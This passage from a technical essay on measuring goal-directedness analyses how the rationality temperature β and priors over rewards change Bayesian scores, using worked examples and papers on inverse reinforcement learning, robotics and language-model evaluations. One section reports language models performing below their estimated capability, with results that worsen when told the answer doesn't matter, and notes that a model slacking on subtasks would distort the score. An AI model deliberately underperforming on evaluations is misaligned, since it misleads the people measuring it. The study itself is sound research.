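The best β for goal A makes the predicted frequency of A equal to the observed 0.8. This requires e^β = 12, so β = ln 12 ≈ 2.48. Each other outcome then has probability 1/15, and the record has probability 0.8⁸ × (1/15)² = 7.46 × 10⁻⁴ under goal A. The other three goals add almost nothing, so the evidence is a quarter of this, 1.86 × 10⁻⁴. At equal prior odds, the posterior probability of an agent is 1.86/(1.86 + 0.78), or 0.71.

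At β = 1, an agent with goal A would choose A only 48% of the time, less often than in this record. The evidence is 2.00 × 10⁻⁵ and the posterior falls to 0.20. At β = 5, the agent would choose A 98% of the time and B with a probability of only 0.0066, so the two Bs in the record lower the evidence to 9.3 × 10⁻⁶ and the posterior to 0.11.

The posterior over the four goals hardly changes as β changes. Goal A has a probability of 99.7% at β = 1 and more than 99.9999% at the two higher values. An observer using β = 5 would be practically certain that the goal is A, if there is one, but would put the probability that the behaviour comes from an agent at about one in nine.

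### Averaging over the noise

The comparison that gives 0.71 favours the agent model, because the observer chose β after seeing the record, whereas the goal-free model averaged over every possible set of frequencies. If the observer also chose the frequencies that best fit the record, its probability under the goal-free model would be 0.8⁸ × 0.2² = 6.7 × 10⁻³, and the posterior for an agent would be 0.03.

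It is fairer to average on both sides, as Orseau and colleagues do with their ε-greedy agents and a uniform prior on ε. For goal A, eight choices are optimal and two are not. Each of the two mistakes could have been any of three outcomes, so the probability of the record is

(1/3)² × 8! 2!/11! = 1/4,455,

or 2.24 × 10⁻⁴. Goals C and D each give the record five times the probability that goal B does, because never choosing an outcome counts as consistent avoidance. All three are tiny, though. The evidence comes to 5.70 × 10⁻⁵ and the posterior for an agent to 0.42.

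The posterior falls from 0.71 to 0.42 because of the averaging, not the change of noise rule. With one rewarded outcome and three equal alternatives, a Boltzmann agent is equivalent to an ε-greedy agent with ε = 3/(e^β + 3), so β = ln 12 corresponds to ε = 0.2. Values of ε above 3/4 correspond to negative β, where the agent avoids its supposed goal. Excluding those values from the prior raises the posterior to 0.49.

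The last two rows of the table change the goal-free model or the prior instead of the noise. One replaces the goal-free model with uniformly random choice. The other keeps the best β but lowers the prior weight of goal A from 1/4 to 1/40 and divides the remaining weight equally among the other goals.

| Agent model | Goal-free model | Log odds for an agent | Probability of an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
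| β = 1 | Unknown frequencies | −1.36 | 0.20 |
| β = ln 12 | Unknown frequencies | +0.88 | 0.71 |
| β = 5 | Unknown frequencies | −2.12 | 0.11 |
| ε averaged | Unknown frequencies | −0.31 | 0.42 |
| ε averaged | Random choice | +4.09 | 0.98 |
| β = ln 12, goal A at 1/40 | Unknown frequencies | −1.43 | 0.19 |

The same ten choices can give a probability of agency from 0.11 to 0.98, depending on the settings, none of which is absurd. Someone who reported only "98% likely to be an agent" would mostly be saying that the system does not choose at random.

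### The same record under MEG

The measure from *Measuring Goal-Directedness* needs no prior on goals. Treating the observed frequencies as the system's policy, its value for goal A is

0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln(1/15) − ln(1/4) = 0.67 nats per choice.

The score for goal B is only 0.007 nats, because the system picks B at close to the chance rate. Goals C and D each score 0.29 nats, with β at minus infinity. The second-best explanation of the record is therefore a tie between the system avoiding C and the system avoiding D.

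If the utility function may assign any values to the four outcomes, the model can also match the system's preference for B over C and D. The score rises to

0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 − ln(1/4) = 0.89 nats per choice.

Ten choices is a small sample for such a flexible fit. A system that chose uniformly at random would average 0.17 nats per choice on the same test, although its true score is zero.

MEG and the log odds differ here by two deductions. The score for goal A totals 6.66 nats over ten choices. The log odds at the best β in the table are 0.88 nats, which is that total minus 1.39 nats (ln 4) for not knowing the goal beforehand and 4.40 nats for the goal-free model's gain over random choice. MEG omits both deductions, so it is positive for this record even where the Bayesian comparison favours the goal-free model.

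### Free rewards are free frequencies

The goal-free model would gain the same 0.89 nats over random choice if it used its best frequencies. The two scores always match in a one-step choice, because the Boltzmann rule reproduces any positive frequencies p when each outcome has the reward ln(p)/β. To match this record, the reward for A must exceed the reward for B by ln 4/β. The rewards for C and D must be low enough to bring their frequencies close to zero, because the model can never reach zero exactly.

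This is the theorem of Cao and colleagues with the discount factor set to zero, which removes the future from their formula and leaves the logarithm of the frequency plus a constant. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues, 2025) restates the general theorem and builds an estimation method on it. The method first estimates the policy from the observed actions, without reference to a reward, and then uses a least-squares rule to choose one of the many rewards compatible with that estimate. The reward can't predict the observed choices any better than the estimated policy does, because it is a translation of that policy.

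Averaging over the compatible rewards doesn't help either, because the average is again the list of frequencies in another form. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, wanted a reward that would carry an expert's behaviour over to new environments, so they averaged all the rewards within a bounded set that explain the expert's policy under the Boltzmann rule. Up to rescaling, the average reward for an action is the logarithm of its probability divided by the probability of the most likely action. For the ten choices, this gives 0 for A and −1.39 for B. C and D would get minus infinity, which Lazzati and Metelli avoid by setting a minimum for the estimated probabilities. With a minimum of 0.01, both get −4.38.

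If the rewards are free, only the prior on them can separate the agent model from the goal-free model, and some priors don't separate them at all. Suppose the observer draws four numbers from an exponential distribution, takes their logarithms, divides by β and uses the results as the rewards of the four outcomes. The Boltzmann frequencies are then spread evenly over all possible sets of four, exactly as in the goal-free model. The evidence is 1/12,870 under both models, so the posterior probability of an agent is one half. It would be one half for any other record too, including a million As in a row. Yet this prior looks ordinary, with a single peak and a somewhat longer tail towards low rewards.

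A uniform prior on rewards between −1 and 1, by contrast, excludes the observed frequency of 0.8 from the start when β is 1, because no outcome can then have a probability above 0.71. Lazzati and Metelli prove that a uniform prior over such a range can favour some policies over others, because more of the allowed rewards lead to them. They treat this as a bias and design a prior under which every policy has the same volume of compatible rewards, provided that no action is too improbable. Their prior suits someone who wants to copy an expert without prejudging what the expert will do. A score of goal-directedness, however, needs a prior that favours some policies, because an agent model that favoured the same policies as its rival would make the same predictions.

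### What the four sharp goals assume

The prior with four goals does favour policies in which one outcome stands out and the other three are about equally common. If the system had picked A eight times, B once and C once, the posterior at the best β would have been 0.83 instead of 0.71, only because the two mistakes were spread more evenly.

The assumption matters more as the record grows. With 80 As and 20 Bs, the proportions are the same as before, but the posterior with ε averaged drops from 0.42 to about one in eight million. The system's steady preference for B over C and D can't be a coincidence now, and none of the four goals explains it. Yet someone who likes A best and B second is surely no less goal-directed than someone whose lapses are random. An observer could fix this by adding a goal that gives B a smaller reward than A, but adding goals whenever the existing ones don't fit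 the data would lead back to free rewards.

The comparison can just as easily make the opposite error and classify a non-agent as an agent. A four-sided die weighted so heavily that it lands on A a hundred times in a row gets a posterior probability of 0.998 of being an agent. The comparison depends only on the pattern of frequencies, and the die's frequencies fit the pattern that the four goals predict.

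### What planning adds

When a system acts in many different states, a single reward has to account for its choices in all of them. Suppose the system makes its ten choices at ten different junctions in a maze, each with four exits, and goal A is now a place. At each junction, exactly one exit is on the shortest route to A, and it is not always in the same direction. The system takes that exit at eight junctions and a different exit at the other two. Under goal A, the ε-greedy calculation is unchanged, so the record still has probability 1/4,455.

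The goal-free model now has a separate set of unknown frequencies for each junction, so the choice at one junction doesn't affect its predictions for the next. Its evidence falls from 7.77 × 10⁻⁵ to (1/4)¹⁰, the same as for random choice. With goal A alone, the posterior for an agent then rises from 0.42 to 0.98.

In an intermediate case, the system visits five junctions twice each, taking the right exit both times at four of them and the same wrong exit both times at the fifth. The goal-free model now gives the two choices at each junction a probability of 1/4 × 2/5, or 1/10, so its evidence is 10⁻⁵. The posterior is also intermediate, at 0.85. A goal has an advantage over separate frequencies because it predicts what the system will do somewhere new, which they can't. A goal-free rule that links the junctions, such as "take the widest exit", might predict this as well as the goal does.

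Many states alone aren't enough, because a reward that can depend on both the place and the action can still reproduce the policy at each junction separately. The posterior returns to one half if the rewards at each junction follow the exponential recipe and the agent considers only the next reward.

Rewards that depend only on the state are harder to fit. Cao and colleagues show that such a reward exists only if a single list of state values satisfies an equation for every action in every state. On the nine-cell board from the beginning, this means 36 equations in nine unknowns, though nine of the equations are trivial because they compare an action with itself. Only eight numbers can be adjusted to match the policy's 27, because adding the same constant to all nine state values changes nothing.

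The equations exclude some behaviour, because the odds between two moves can depend only on the values of the cells they lead to. The middle cell of the left column and the middle cell of the bottom row are each next to both the starting corner and the centre. If the robot moves to the first of these cells four times as often as to the second when it stands in the corner, it must do the same when it stands in the centre. In the starting corner, moving south and moving west both leave the robot where it is, so it must do both equally often. A robot that chooses south on 60% of its moves there and west on 10% does not fit any reward on cells, whatever the value of β.

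## How the rationality temperature changes the score

In the record of ten choices, changing β alone moved the posterior probability of an agent between 0.11 and 0.71. An observer can avoid this by estimating β from the behaviour, but only after fixing the size of the rewards, because the likelihood depends on β and the reward through their product.

### Why behaviour fixes only a product

Multiply every reward by a number c > 0. Every discounted total grows by the same factor and the best policy stays the best, so

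Q(s, a; cR) = c Q(s, a; R).

If the observer also divides β by c, the two changes cancel:

exp((β/c) Q(s, a; cR)) = exp(β Q(s, a; R)).

Multiplying the reward by a positive constant and dividing β by the same constant leaves the product of β and each action's value unchanged. This is true for the observed action and for every alternative in the denominator of the Boltzmann rule, so the likelihood stays the same. On the nine-cell board, a reward of 1 in the top right corner with β = 5 gives the same predictions as a reward of 100 with β = 0.05, so no amount of data can favour one over the other.

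In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) state this equivalence for a robot that learns what a person wants, and conclude that the magnitude of β has no universal meaning. To make values of β comparable, they represent each candidate goal as a vector of weights and scale every vector to length 1.

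The best β depends on how the rewards are scaled. For goal A in the ten choices, the rewards (1, 0, 0, 0) have length 1 and the best β is 2.48. Subtracting 1 from all four rewards changes no choice, but the new rewards (0, −1, −1, −1) have length √3, and rescaling them to length 1 raises the best β to 4.30. If the observer shifts the rewards to average zero before rescaling, the best β is 2.15. All three values describe the same behaviour. A comparison of fitted β across systems therefore means little unless they all use the same convention, and even then a different convention could change the ranking.

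### β and the width of a Laplace prior

If the Laplace prior has width b (2σ in Ramachandran and Amir's notation), a reward r has density proportional to exp(−|r|/b). The scaled reward x = βr then also has a Laplace distribution, with width βb. The likelihood depends only on x, so the evidence depends on β and b only through their product βb.

Fitting β under this prior is the same as fitting the prior's width. The behaviour supports "this system is very rational" and "this system's rewards are large" equally. Fitting β is likewise equivalent to fitting the standard deviation of a Gaussian prior or the bound of a uniform one.

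Searching for the single most probable pair of β and reward creates a worse problem. Up to a constant, and with no prior on β, the quantity to maximise is

ln P(D | x) − Σ |x| / (βb).

The observer can reduce the penalty without changing the likelihood by holding x fixed, raising β and shrinking the rewards to x/β. No pair of β and rewards is best, because a larger β always gives a smaller penalty. In the limit, as β grows and the rewards shrink towards zero, the fit is the one the observer would have obtained without the prior.

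The table shows this for the ten choices, with b = 1 and a non-zero reward allowed only for A. The total is the log likelihood minus the penalty. The last column gives the likelihood averaged over the prior instead of the likelihood under the best reward.

| β | Most probable reward for A | Log likelihood | Penalty | Total | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.95 | −7.46 | 1.95 | −9.40 | 7.3 × 10⁻⁵ |
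| 10 | 0.24 | −7.20 | 0.24 | −7.45 | 5.9 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 100 | 0.025 | −7.20 | 0.02 | −7.23 | 7.5 × 10⁻⁶ |

The total keeps rising with β, but the evidence peaks at 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ near β = 2.4 and then falls. It falls because a large β spreads the prior over preferences much stronger than eight choices in ten would suggest. Averaging over rewards therefore gives β a finite best value, but that value depends on the prior's width, b. With b = 0.1, the peak would move to β = 24.

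### Four ways to treat β

The simplest approach is to fix β. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, note that earlier work often leaves β out, which sets it to 1, or picks a value by rule of thumb. If the prior allows rewards of any size, fixing β just sets the unit in which reward is measured. But when the prior fixes the size of rewards, as with four goals worth 1 each, β determines how often the system is expected to make mistakes, and the evidence depends heavily on it.

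Setting β too high can reduce the evidence for the agent model far more than setting it too low. The loss from a low β is limited because the agent model becomes random choice at β = 0, but the loss from a high β has no limit. At β = 10, each of the two Bs lowers the log-likelihood by about 10 nats, and the evidence falls to 5 × 10⁻¹⁰, nearly 2,000 times lower than under random choice.

Maximising over β removes that danger but brings back the bias already seen with MEG. When the rival model chooses actions uniformly at random, the score can't be negative, even if the system also chooses its actions that way.

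Averaging over a prior on β is fairer, but the score then depends on the prior's range. With a uniform prior on β from 0 to 5, the ten choices give an agent a posterior of 0.50 against the model with unknown frequencies. Extending the range to 10 lowers the posterior to 0.33, and extending it to 100 lowers it to 0.05, because a wider prior puts more weight on nearly perfect agents, which the two Bs rule out. The uniform prior on ε in *Agents and Devices* needs no upper limit on β. For these four goals, it is equivalent to a bell-shaped (logistic) prior on β centred at ln 3, or about 1.1.

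The last treatment lets β vary by state, because no single β fits a robot that slips equally often at every distance from the goal. On the nine-cell board, the Q-values of a correct move and a wasted one differ by γ^d, where d is the number of moves to the goal. At β = 5 and γ = 0.9, the correct move is 90 times as likely as the wasted one under the model when the goal is one move away. On a larger board, with the goal 20 moves away, it would be only 1.8 times as likely.

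Lerner (2024), in *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality*, makes the probability of a path proportional to exp(−Σ β(s) C(s)), where C(s) is the cost of each state on the way. The scaling problem then appears separately in every state, because someone who pays little attention to a high cost looks the same as someone who pays close attention to a low one. Lerner acknowledges that β and C are redundant if the observer watches only one person, and proposes watching several people who share a goal but struggle in different places. The paper is preliminary. In its one small grid test, the method recovered the parameters of simulated paths, but Lerner did not get the larger experiments to run.

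Even if the rewards are known, a model with a separate noise level for each state can attribute any mistake to noise. For the system that chose the right exit at eight of ten junctions, a model with the best non-negative β at each junction predicts eight moves perfectly and the other two at chance, for a probability of 1/16. Averaging over a separate uniform ε at each junction gives 1/9,216, about half of the 1/4,455 that a single shared ε gives. The extra freedom therefore appears to help greatly if the observer maximises and to hurt slightly if the observer averages.

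### Low β as a sign of a missing goal

Some roboticists use the fitted β as a score, but not as a measure of rationality. In *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018) call it model confidence. A small drone has to cross a room where a person is walking. Its model assumes that the person takes the most direct route to a known destination, with a reward of minus the distance walked. Distance fixes the scale of the reward, so the values of β are comparable over time.

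The drone keeps a probability for each of about ten logarithmically spaced values of β and updates these probabilities after every step the person takes. Between updates, it makes the probabilities slightly more equal so that older steps count for less. When low values of β become more probable, the drone predicts a wider spread of positions for the person and plans a more cautious route.

Fisac and colleagues recorded 48 walks by 16 people and replayed them around simulated drones. One drone inferred β, and the other two kept it fixed at 0.05 and at 10. When people walked straight to a goal in the drones' model, all three did about equally well. When people stepped around a coffee spill that wasn't in the model, the drone that inferred β almost always kept a safe distance and arrived sooner than the other two, which came closer to the person. When people visited two modeled goals and then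 returned to their starting point, which wasn't modeled as a goal, the three drones kept similar distances, but the one that inferred β was several seconds faster.

This is good evidence that a drone should trust its forecast less after a surprise, but poor evidence that β measures goal-directedness, because the people heading back to the start were walking to a destination. The drone doesn't need to know whether a person is aimless or has an unlisted goal, since it should be careful in both cases. *Online Update of Safety Assurances Using Confidence-Based Predictions* (2022) interprets β the same way but gives it only two possible values. The higher value, 1, represents full confidence in the model, and the designer chooses the lower one based on how much spread in the person's actions the robot should guard against.

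Bobu and colleagues apply the idea to goals themselves. Their robot arm carries a cup from a shelf to a table, and a person demonstrates the task by guiding the arm. The robot's model includes three features the person might care about, which are efficient movement, keeping the cup near the table and keeping it away from a laptop. The robot computes a joint posterior over β and the weights of these features. If the most probable β is low for every set of weights, the robot can ask for clarification or ignore the demonstration.

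Three demonstrations illustrate this. The first was a computer-generated path that kept the cup as close to the table as possible, and the posterior put high probability on the correct weights and the highest available β. A human demonstration with the same aim also led to the correct weights, but with a lower β. The third path was computer-generated and optimal for keeping the cup away from the person's body, but distance from the body wasn't one of the robot's three features. The posterior spread almost evenly over all the weights, at the lowest values of β.

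An agent that pursues a goal flawlessly can get the lowest score if that goal isn't on the list of candidate goals. The joint posterior distinguishes this case from noisy pursuit of a listed goal, where the weights are still fairly certain, but not from random movement, which would also leave the weights uncertain and β low.

Bobu and colleagues then recruited 12 people to guide a robot arm with seven joints. When the people tried to avoid the laptop, a single good demonstration gave a high β for the correct weights. Combining all the demonstrations lowered β slightly, because some people had done worse than others.

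They estimate β differently when a person pushes the arm to correct it during a task. Let u be the push and u* the gentlest push that would have changed the features by the same amount. The estimate is

β = k / (2λ (|u|² − |u*|²)),

where k is the number of dimensions of the push and λ is the weight on effort. Someone who wants the cup nearer the table and pushes straight down gets a high β, while a mostly sideways push gets a low one. To learn which values count as low, Bobu and colleagues collected pushes from people whose aims they already knew, some of which the robot's features could explain and some of which they couldn't. A threshold for β thus came from calibration data, not from the theory.

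They also warn that the method can miss an unlisted goal. If a listed goal fits the behaviour fairly well, the robot may treat the remaining mismatch as slight noise. The risk grows with the number of goals the robot considers, and only observing more varied behaviour can expose the error.

### Calibrating β on known rewards

Ghosal and colleagues study how much a wrong β harms the inferred reward. In their simulations, people navigated grids whose coloured cells carried different rewards. An observer first estimated β from five pieces of feedback under each of four known rewards, then used that estimate and five more pieces of feedback to infer an unknown reward from 1,000 candidate functions. When the simulated people were noisy, estimating β worked much better than assuming β = 1 and almost as well as knowing the true value.

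Overestimating β did more damage than underestimating it. If a person picks an option worth g less than the best one, the probability of that choice under the true reward is at most exp(−βg), so the mistake counts exponentially more against the true reward as β rises. The evidence for the ten choices shows the same asymmetry.

They also argue that if the person never makes a mistake, no candidate reward fits better than the true one, whatever β the observer assumes. The proof omits the normalising sum in the Boltzmann rule. With the sum included, doubling the true reward makes perfect choices more probable at any finite β above zero. The doubled reward then fits better than the true one, so the claim needs some restriction on the candidate rewards.

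Next they simulated people with systematic biases, all with a β of 1 relative to their own distorted values. Some were short-sighted, some attended only to the most intense moments, and some were too optimistic about what would happen. Fitting β improved the inferred reward for the first two biases but not for optimism. The fitted β for short-sighted people was similar whatever the reward, but for optimists it varied with the reward, so it didn't describe the person. With extreme short-sightedness, the Boltzmann model could reproduce the behaviour almost exactly but recovered the true reward less well than a model that included the bias.

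In a small study, seven people gave demonstrations through slippery controls and also compared pairs of paths, with the same rewards in both tasks. Their comparisons were close to optimal but their demonstrations were not, and fitting β helped with the demonstrations. Since the rewards were the same, the difference came from the difficulty of the task.

Calibration on known rewards can measure that difficulty, but it requires people who will adopt a goal on request. An observer who doesn't know whether a system has goals can't assume that it will adopt one.

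### Five mice with the same β

The mouse that found the cheese on 80% of trials had a fitted β of 0.69. Five mice in the table have this success rate, for different reasons. The cheese is on each side equally often, and a lamp is on in 40% of the trials.

| Cause of the misses | What the mouse does | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Weak goal | Often follows a passing whim | Hunger reduces the misses |
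| Poor ability | Always follows its nose, which is wrong one time in five | A stronger smell reduces the misses, but hunger doesn't |
| False belief | Expects the cheese on the left when the lamp is on | The misses stop when the mouse can see the cheese |
| Systematic bias | Turns left out of habit when the lamp is on | The misses continue when the mouse can see the cheese |
| Missing hypothesis | Prefers water, which is opposite the cheese on 20% of trials | The misses stop when the experimenter removes the water |

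Only the first mouse is less goal-directed in the ordinary sense, though some people would say the fourth is too. An observer who records the lamp or the water could predict the last three mice perfectly, so the noise in their β comes from the observer's model. The mouse with the false belief and the mouse with the habit behave identically until the experimenter changes the set-up.

Most of the tests in the last column are interventions, similar to Kenton and colleagues' test of whether a system would adapt if its actions had different consequences. A longer record from the same set-up would make the estimate of 0.69 more precise, but it wouldn't show which mouse produced it.

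### Consistent mistakes

Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, show that the Boltzmann rule predicts habits badly. Someone can walk to work by route A, B or C, with rewards of 4, 5 and 1, and takes route A four days in a row. If the observer knows the rewards and sets β to 1, the rule still gives route B a probability of 72% on the fifth day. Past choices don't affect the prediction because the rule treats mistakes on different days as independent.

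Fitting β hardly helps. The best value is (ln 3)/4, or about 0.27, at which the model's average reward equals the 4 that the commuter receives. The model then gives route A a probability of 0.36, barely above the 1/3 expected from random choice. The fitted β is close to zero even though the commuter is perfectly consistent and earns nearly the maximum reward.

Laidlaw and Dragan's alternative applies the Boltzmann rule to whole policies instead of separate actions:

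P(π) ∝ exp(β J(π)),

where J(π) is the expected total reward of policy π. Good policies are more likely beforehand, and each observed action then shifts belief towards the policies that would produce it. After four days on route A, this model gives route A a probability of 73%.

A test of the policy model used recordings of pairs of people playing Overcooked, a video game about cooking together. In all three kitchens, the ordinary Boltzmann model predicted people's moves no better than random guessing. The policy model adapted to each player within an episode of under three minutes, and predicted almost as well as a model trained on many recordings of other people in the same kitchen. A low β would have seriously misrepresented these players' goal-directedness, since they were cooking soup the whole time.

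At β = 0, the reward drops out of this model, leaving a base distribution that draws the action probabilities in each state independently. When its concentration parameter α is 1, that distribution is uniform, as in the goal-free model with unknown frequencies. Laidlaw and Dragan use 0.2, which favours more consistent habits. Raising β above zero then tests whether the habits serve the reward, while the models with and without a goal get the same credit for consistency.

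For the commuter's four days, the ordinary Boltzmann rule at its best β gives a probability of 0.017. The goal-free model with unknown frequencies gives 0.067, about four times as high. The policy model with α = 1 and β = 1 gives 0.077, a lead of only 0.14 nats over the goal-free model, which seems about right for four days on the second-best route.

The policy model still doesn't explain why the person avoids route B. Habit, a bakery on route A, or a false belief that route B is closed would each produce the same record. Laidlaw and Dragan also assume that the observer knows the reward, and leave inferring it to future work.

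### Separating ability from goal pursuit

The ratio that Everitt and colleagues use for language models is meant to remove ability from the score. In one of their tasks, a model has to plan two towers of nearly equal height and then build them, while the environment replaces some of its actions with random ones and inserts irrelevant text. None of the models did this perfectly, but Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored close to 1 because they did about as well as their separate skills allowed. OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-4o could build a specified tower almost flawlessly when that was the whole task, but did no better than the others on the full one, so they scored lower. A β fitted only to results from the full task would not reflect this difference.

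Changing the system prompt is closer to changing a model's motivation than its ability. In a task that required measuring blocks, telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its results, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse. Even with encouragement, it performed well below its estimated capability.

The method assumes that short subtasks demand less motivation than long tasks. If a model also slacks on the subtasks, the estimate of its capability is too low and its score is too high. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that models may have other goals, such as finishing quickly, which their training may have encouraged. Pursuing such a goal would count as a lack of goal-directedness, so the ratio accounts for poor ability but not for goals missing from the hypotheses.

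False beliefs are harder to separate, because the observer has to know what the system believes. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* tries to read these beliefs from the activations of GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, as it crosses a grid. The researchers trained a small network to reconstruct GPT-OSS-20B's map of the grid, then checked GPT-OSS-20B's moves against that map. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the true grid were right on the reconstructed map.

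This suggests that some apparent noise is competent action based on a false map, but the figure probably overstates how much. An unrelated map would also make some wrong moves look optimal by chance, since two of the four moves are often optimal in an open grid. Of all the model's moves, 82.5% agreed with the decoded map, a smaller share than agreed with the true grid. This is partly because the decoding is imprecise and often places the model or its goal in a neighbouring cell. A β fitted to the decoded beliefs might therefore be lower than one fitted to the true grid.

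In *More Than Irrational*, Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2026) infer a specific limit, the rate at which a simulated agent forgets, from its actions alone. The agent starts in a corridor, can look into a room to see an object, and then has to go to whichever of two exits shows the same object. At every step, each stored memory of the object has a probability θ of disappearing. The agent knows about this limit and plans around it. With θ = 0, it looks once and goes to the correct exit. At 0.4 it spends longer looking, and at 0.7 it goes back to check again after forgetting. With θ = 1, it skips the room and guesses.

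An observer who assumes perfect memory would count the extra looks and the return trips as mistakes and fit a low β. Zhu and colleagues instead compute a posterior over θ. After 100 steps, the posterior mean was on average within 0.01 of the true value, and most of the improvement came in the first 20 to 30 steps. In one run with a true value of 0.4, the posterior shifted between 0.4 and 0.6 for a while, because both limits lead to similar actions.

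These agents followed the same kind of model the observer used, and the observer knew the maze, the reward and the agent's inverse temperature, which was 3 in the reported results. With these fixed, the observer can attribute the remaining errors to memory. An observer who also had to infer the reward could explain the guessing agent's behavior either by its forgetting everything at once or by its not caring which exit it reaches.

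## How the prior over rewards changes the score

Two observers who agree on β can give the same system different scores even if they infer the same goal, because the evidence for an agent is averaged over all the rewards each observer's prior allows. An observer whose prior is spread over many rewards, or over very large ones, assigns less probability to what the system actually does.

### The Occam factor

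MacKay (1992), in *Bayesian Interpolation*, a paper on drawing curves through noisy data, explains how this averaging penalises flexible models. Suppose a model has one adjustable number. Before the data arrive it can lie anywhere in a range of width W, and afterwards only values in a narrower range of width w remain plausible. Then

evidence ≈ best-fit likelihood × w/W.

The ratio w/W is the Occam factor. The model is like W/w separate models, one for each distinguishable value of the number. The data rule out all but one, which had only w/W of the prior probability.

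The ten choices from earlier, eight of A and two of B, show the effect of the prior. Assume that only A has a reward, β is 1, and every reward within some range has the same prior density. The likelihood is highest, at 7.46 × 10⁻⁴, when A's reward is 2.48, and the choices narrow that reward to a range about 2.1 wide. The last column of the table uses the goal-free model with unknown frequencies and equal prior odds.

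| Possible rewards for A | Mean reward after ten choices | Evidence | Probability of an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.05 to 0.05 | 0.005 | 9.7 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.01 |
| −5 to 5 | 2.65 | 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.66 |
| −50 to 50 | 2.69 | 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.17 |
| −500 to 500 | 2.69 | 1.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.02 |

Beyond a range of −5 to 5, each tenfold widening of the prior divides the evidence by ten but hardly changes the inferred reward. The width of the prior therefore matters much more for scoring goal-directedness than for inferring the goal. At the extreme, the flat prior over all real numbers that Ramachandran and Amir allow gives a usable posterior for this record but no usable evidence, because the prior's integral is infinite.

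The Occam factor penalises only flexibility that affects predictions. If a robot can never reach a certain cell, its moves carry no information about that cell's reward, so w equals W and the extra number incurs no penalty. MacKay contrasts this with algorithmic complexity, which isn't tied to a model's predictions.

He also discusses what the physicist E. T. Jaynes called the "Sure Thing" hypothesis, that the data will be exactly what they turned out to be. Its likelihood is 1, higher than that of any serious model, but it belongs to an immense class of similar hypotheses, each of which should get a tiny prior probability. Ten choices among four outcomes produce 4¹⁰ such hypotheses, about a million. If they share the prior equally, together they give every possible record of choices a probability of (1/4)¹⁰, the same as random choice.

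A reward that copies the system's policy is also a Sure Thing, a hypothesis constructed to fit the observed data perfectly. Averaging over all such rewards removes their advantage without anyone having to declare them contrived.

### A very narrow prior and a very wide one

With β fixed, the width of the prior also determines how decisive agents are expected to be. As the prior narrows, the Q-values approach each other and the Boltzmann rule approaches random choice. The first row of the table is close to this limit, since random choice gives the record a probability of 9.5 × 10⁻⁷.

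When the prior over rewards is very wide, the best action usually beats the next best by a large margin, so the agents hardly ever make mistakes. If the rewards of all four outcomes are drawn independently from such a prior, the agent model is nearly an equal mixture of four agents, each of which always picks a different outcome. It gives ten As in a row a probability of almost 1/4, while the goal-free model gives them 1/286, so an agent is 99% probable. The probability that the agent model gives to eight As and two Bs falls towards zero as the prior widens, because only rewards that nearly tie A with B can explain the two Bs.

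Only the product of β and the reward matters, so fixing the size of the rewards separates them from β. *Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning* (2011) does this with a Dirichlet prior, under which rewards are never negative and always sum to one. But the Dirichlet prior has a concentration parameter of its own. At high concentration, all four rewards are close to 1/4, which again predicts random choice unless β is large. At very low concentration, nearly all the reward goes to one outcome, which reproduces the four sharp goals used earlier for the ten choices.

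### Sparse at the peak, dense in the samples

Under a Laplace prior, the most probable reward is often sparse. Suppose a system chooses among four options and picks A three times in ten, β is 1, only A can have a reward, and the prior has width 1. At a reward of zero, the log likelihood rises at a rate of 3 − 10/4 = 0.5 per unit of extra reward, while the prior's penalty rises at a rate of 1. The most probable reward is therefore exactly zero. However, the posterior probability that the reward is exactly zero is still zero, because the prior is continuous and gives no probability to any single value.

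Rewards drawn from the prior aren't even approximately sparse. Gribonval, Cevher and Davies (2011), in *Compressible Distributions for High-dimensional Statistics*, proved this for long lists of numbers drawn independently from a Laplace distribution. If someone keeps the largest fraction κ of the entries and drops the rest, the dropped entries hold a share

1 − κ(1 + ln(1/κ))

of the total absolute value. For κ = 0.1 the share is 67%. On a board of 10,000 cells, the thousand largest rewards would hold only a third of the total.

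Compressed sensing is the recovery of a long signal from few measurements. Gribonval and colleagues show that penalties on absolute values do not owe their success there to the signals following a Laplace distribution, though many people had explained it that way. If the signals followed that distribution and measurements were scarce enough, plain least squares would almost surely beat an estimator that knew in advance which entries were largest.

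Ramachandran and Amir's theorem about Ng and Russell's penalty concerns only the most probable reward, whereas the evidence averages over the whole prior. Under a Laplace prior, that means averaging over agents that care a little about nearly everything, so an observer who expects agents with one or two definite goals needs a different prior.

One option is a spike-and-slab prior, which sets each state's reward to exactly zero with some probability (the spike) and otherwise draws it from a continuous distribution (the slab). Another is to fix the number of non-zero rewards at k and choose at random which states have them. *Bayesian Nonparametric Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Michini and How, 2012) uses the strictest version, in which one state has a positive reward and all the others have none.

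A reward for reaching a single state can't explain a complicated task, so one method sorts the observed moves into groups and gives each group its own rewarded state, or subgoal. The prior favours having few groups. The i-th move starts a new group with probability η/(i − 1 + η), and otherwise joins an existing group with probability proportional to that group's size. With η = 1, the prior probability that ten moves all share one subgoal is 1/10, and the probability that each has its own is about one in 3.6 million.

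This prior changes which behaviour looks goal-directed. No single reward on cells fits the robot that patrols the edge of the nine-cell board clockwise, but four corner subgoals predict every move if β is high enough. To save computation, Michini and How consider only the states that the demonstrator visited as possible subgoals. This is reasonable for finding subgoals, but it would distort a score because the observer would choose the prior after seeing the data. If a robot visits 20 of 10,000 cells, the prior weight of each visited cell rises from 1/10,000 to 1/20, which adds 6.2 nats per subgoal to the evidence for an agent.

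### Sparse is not the same as simple

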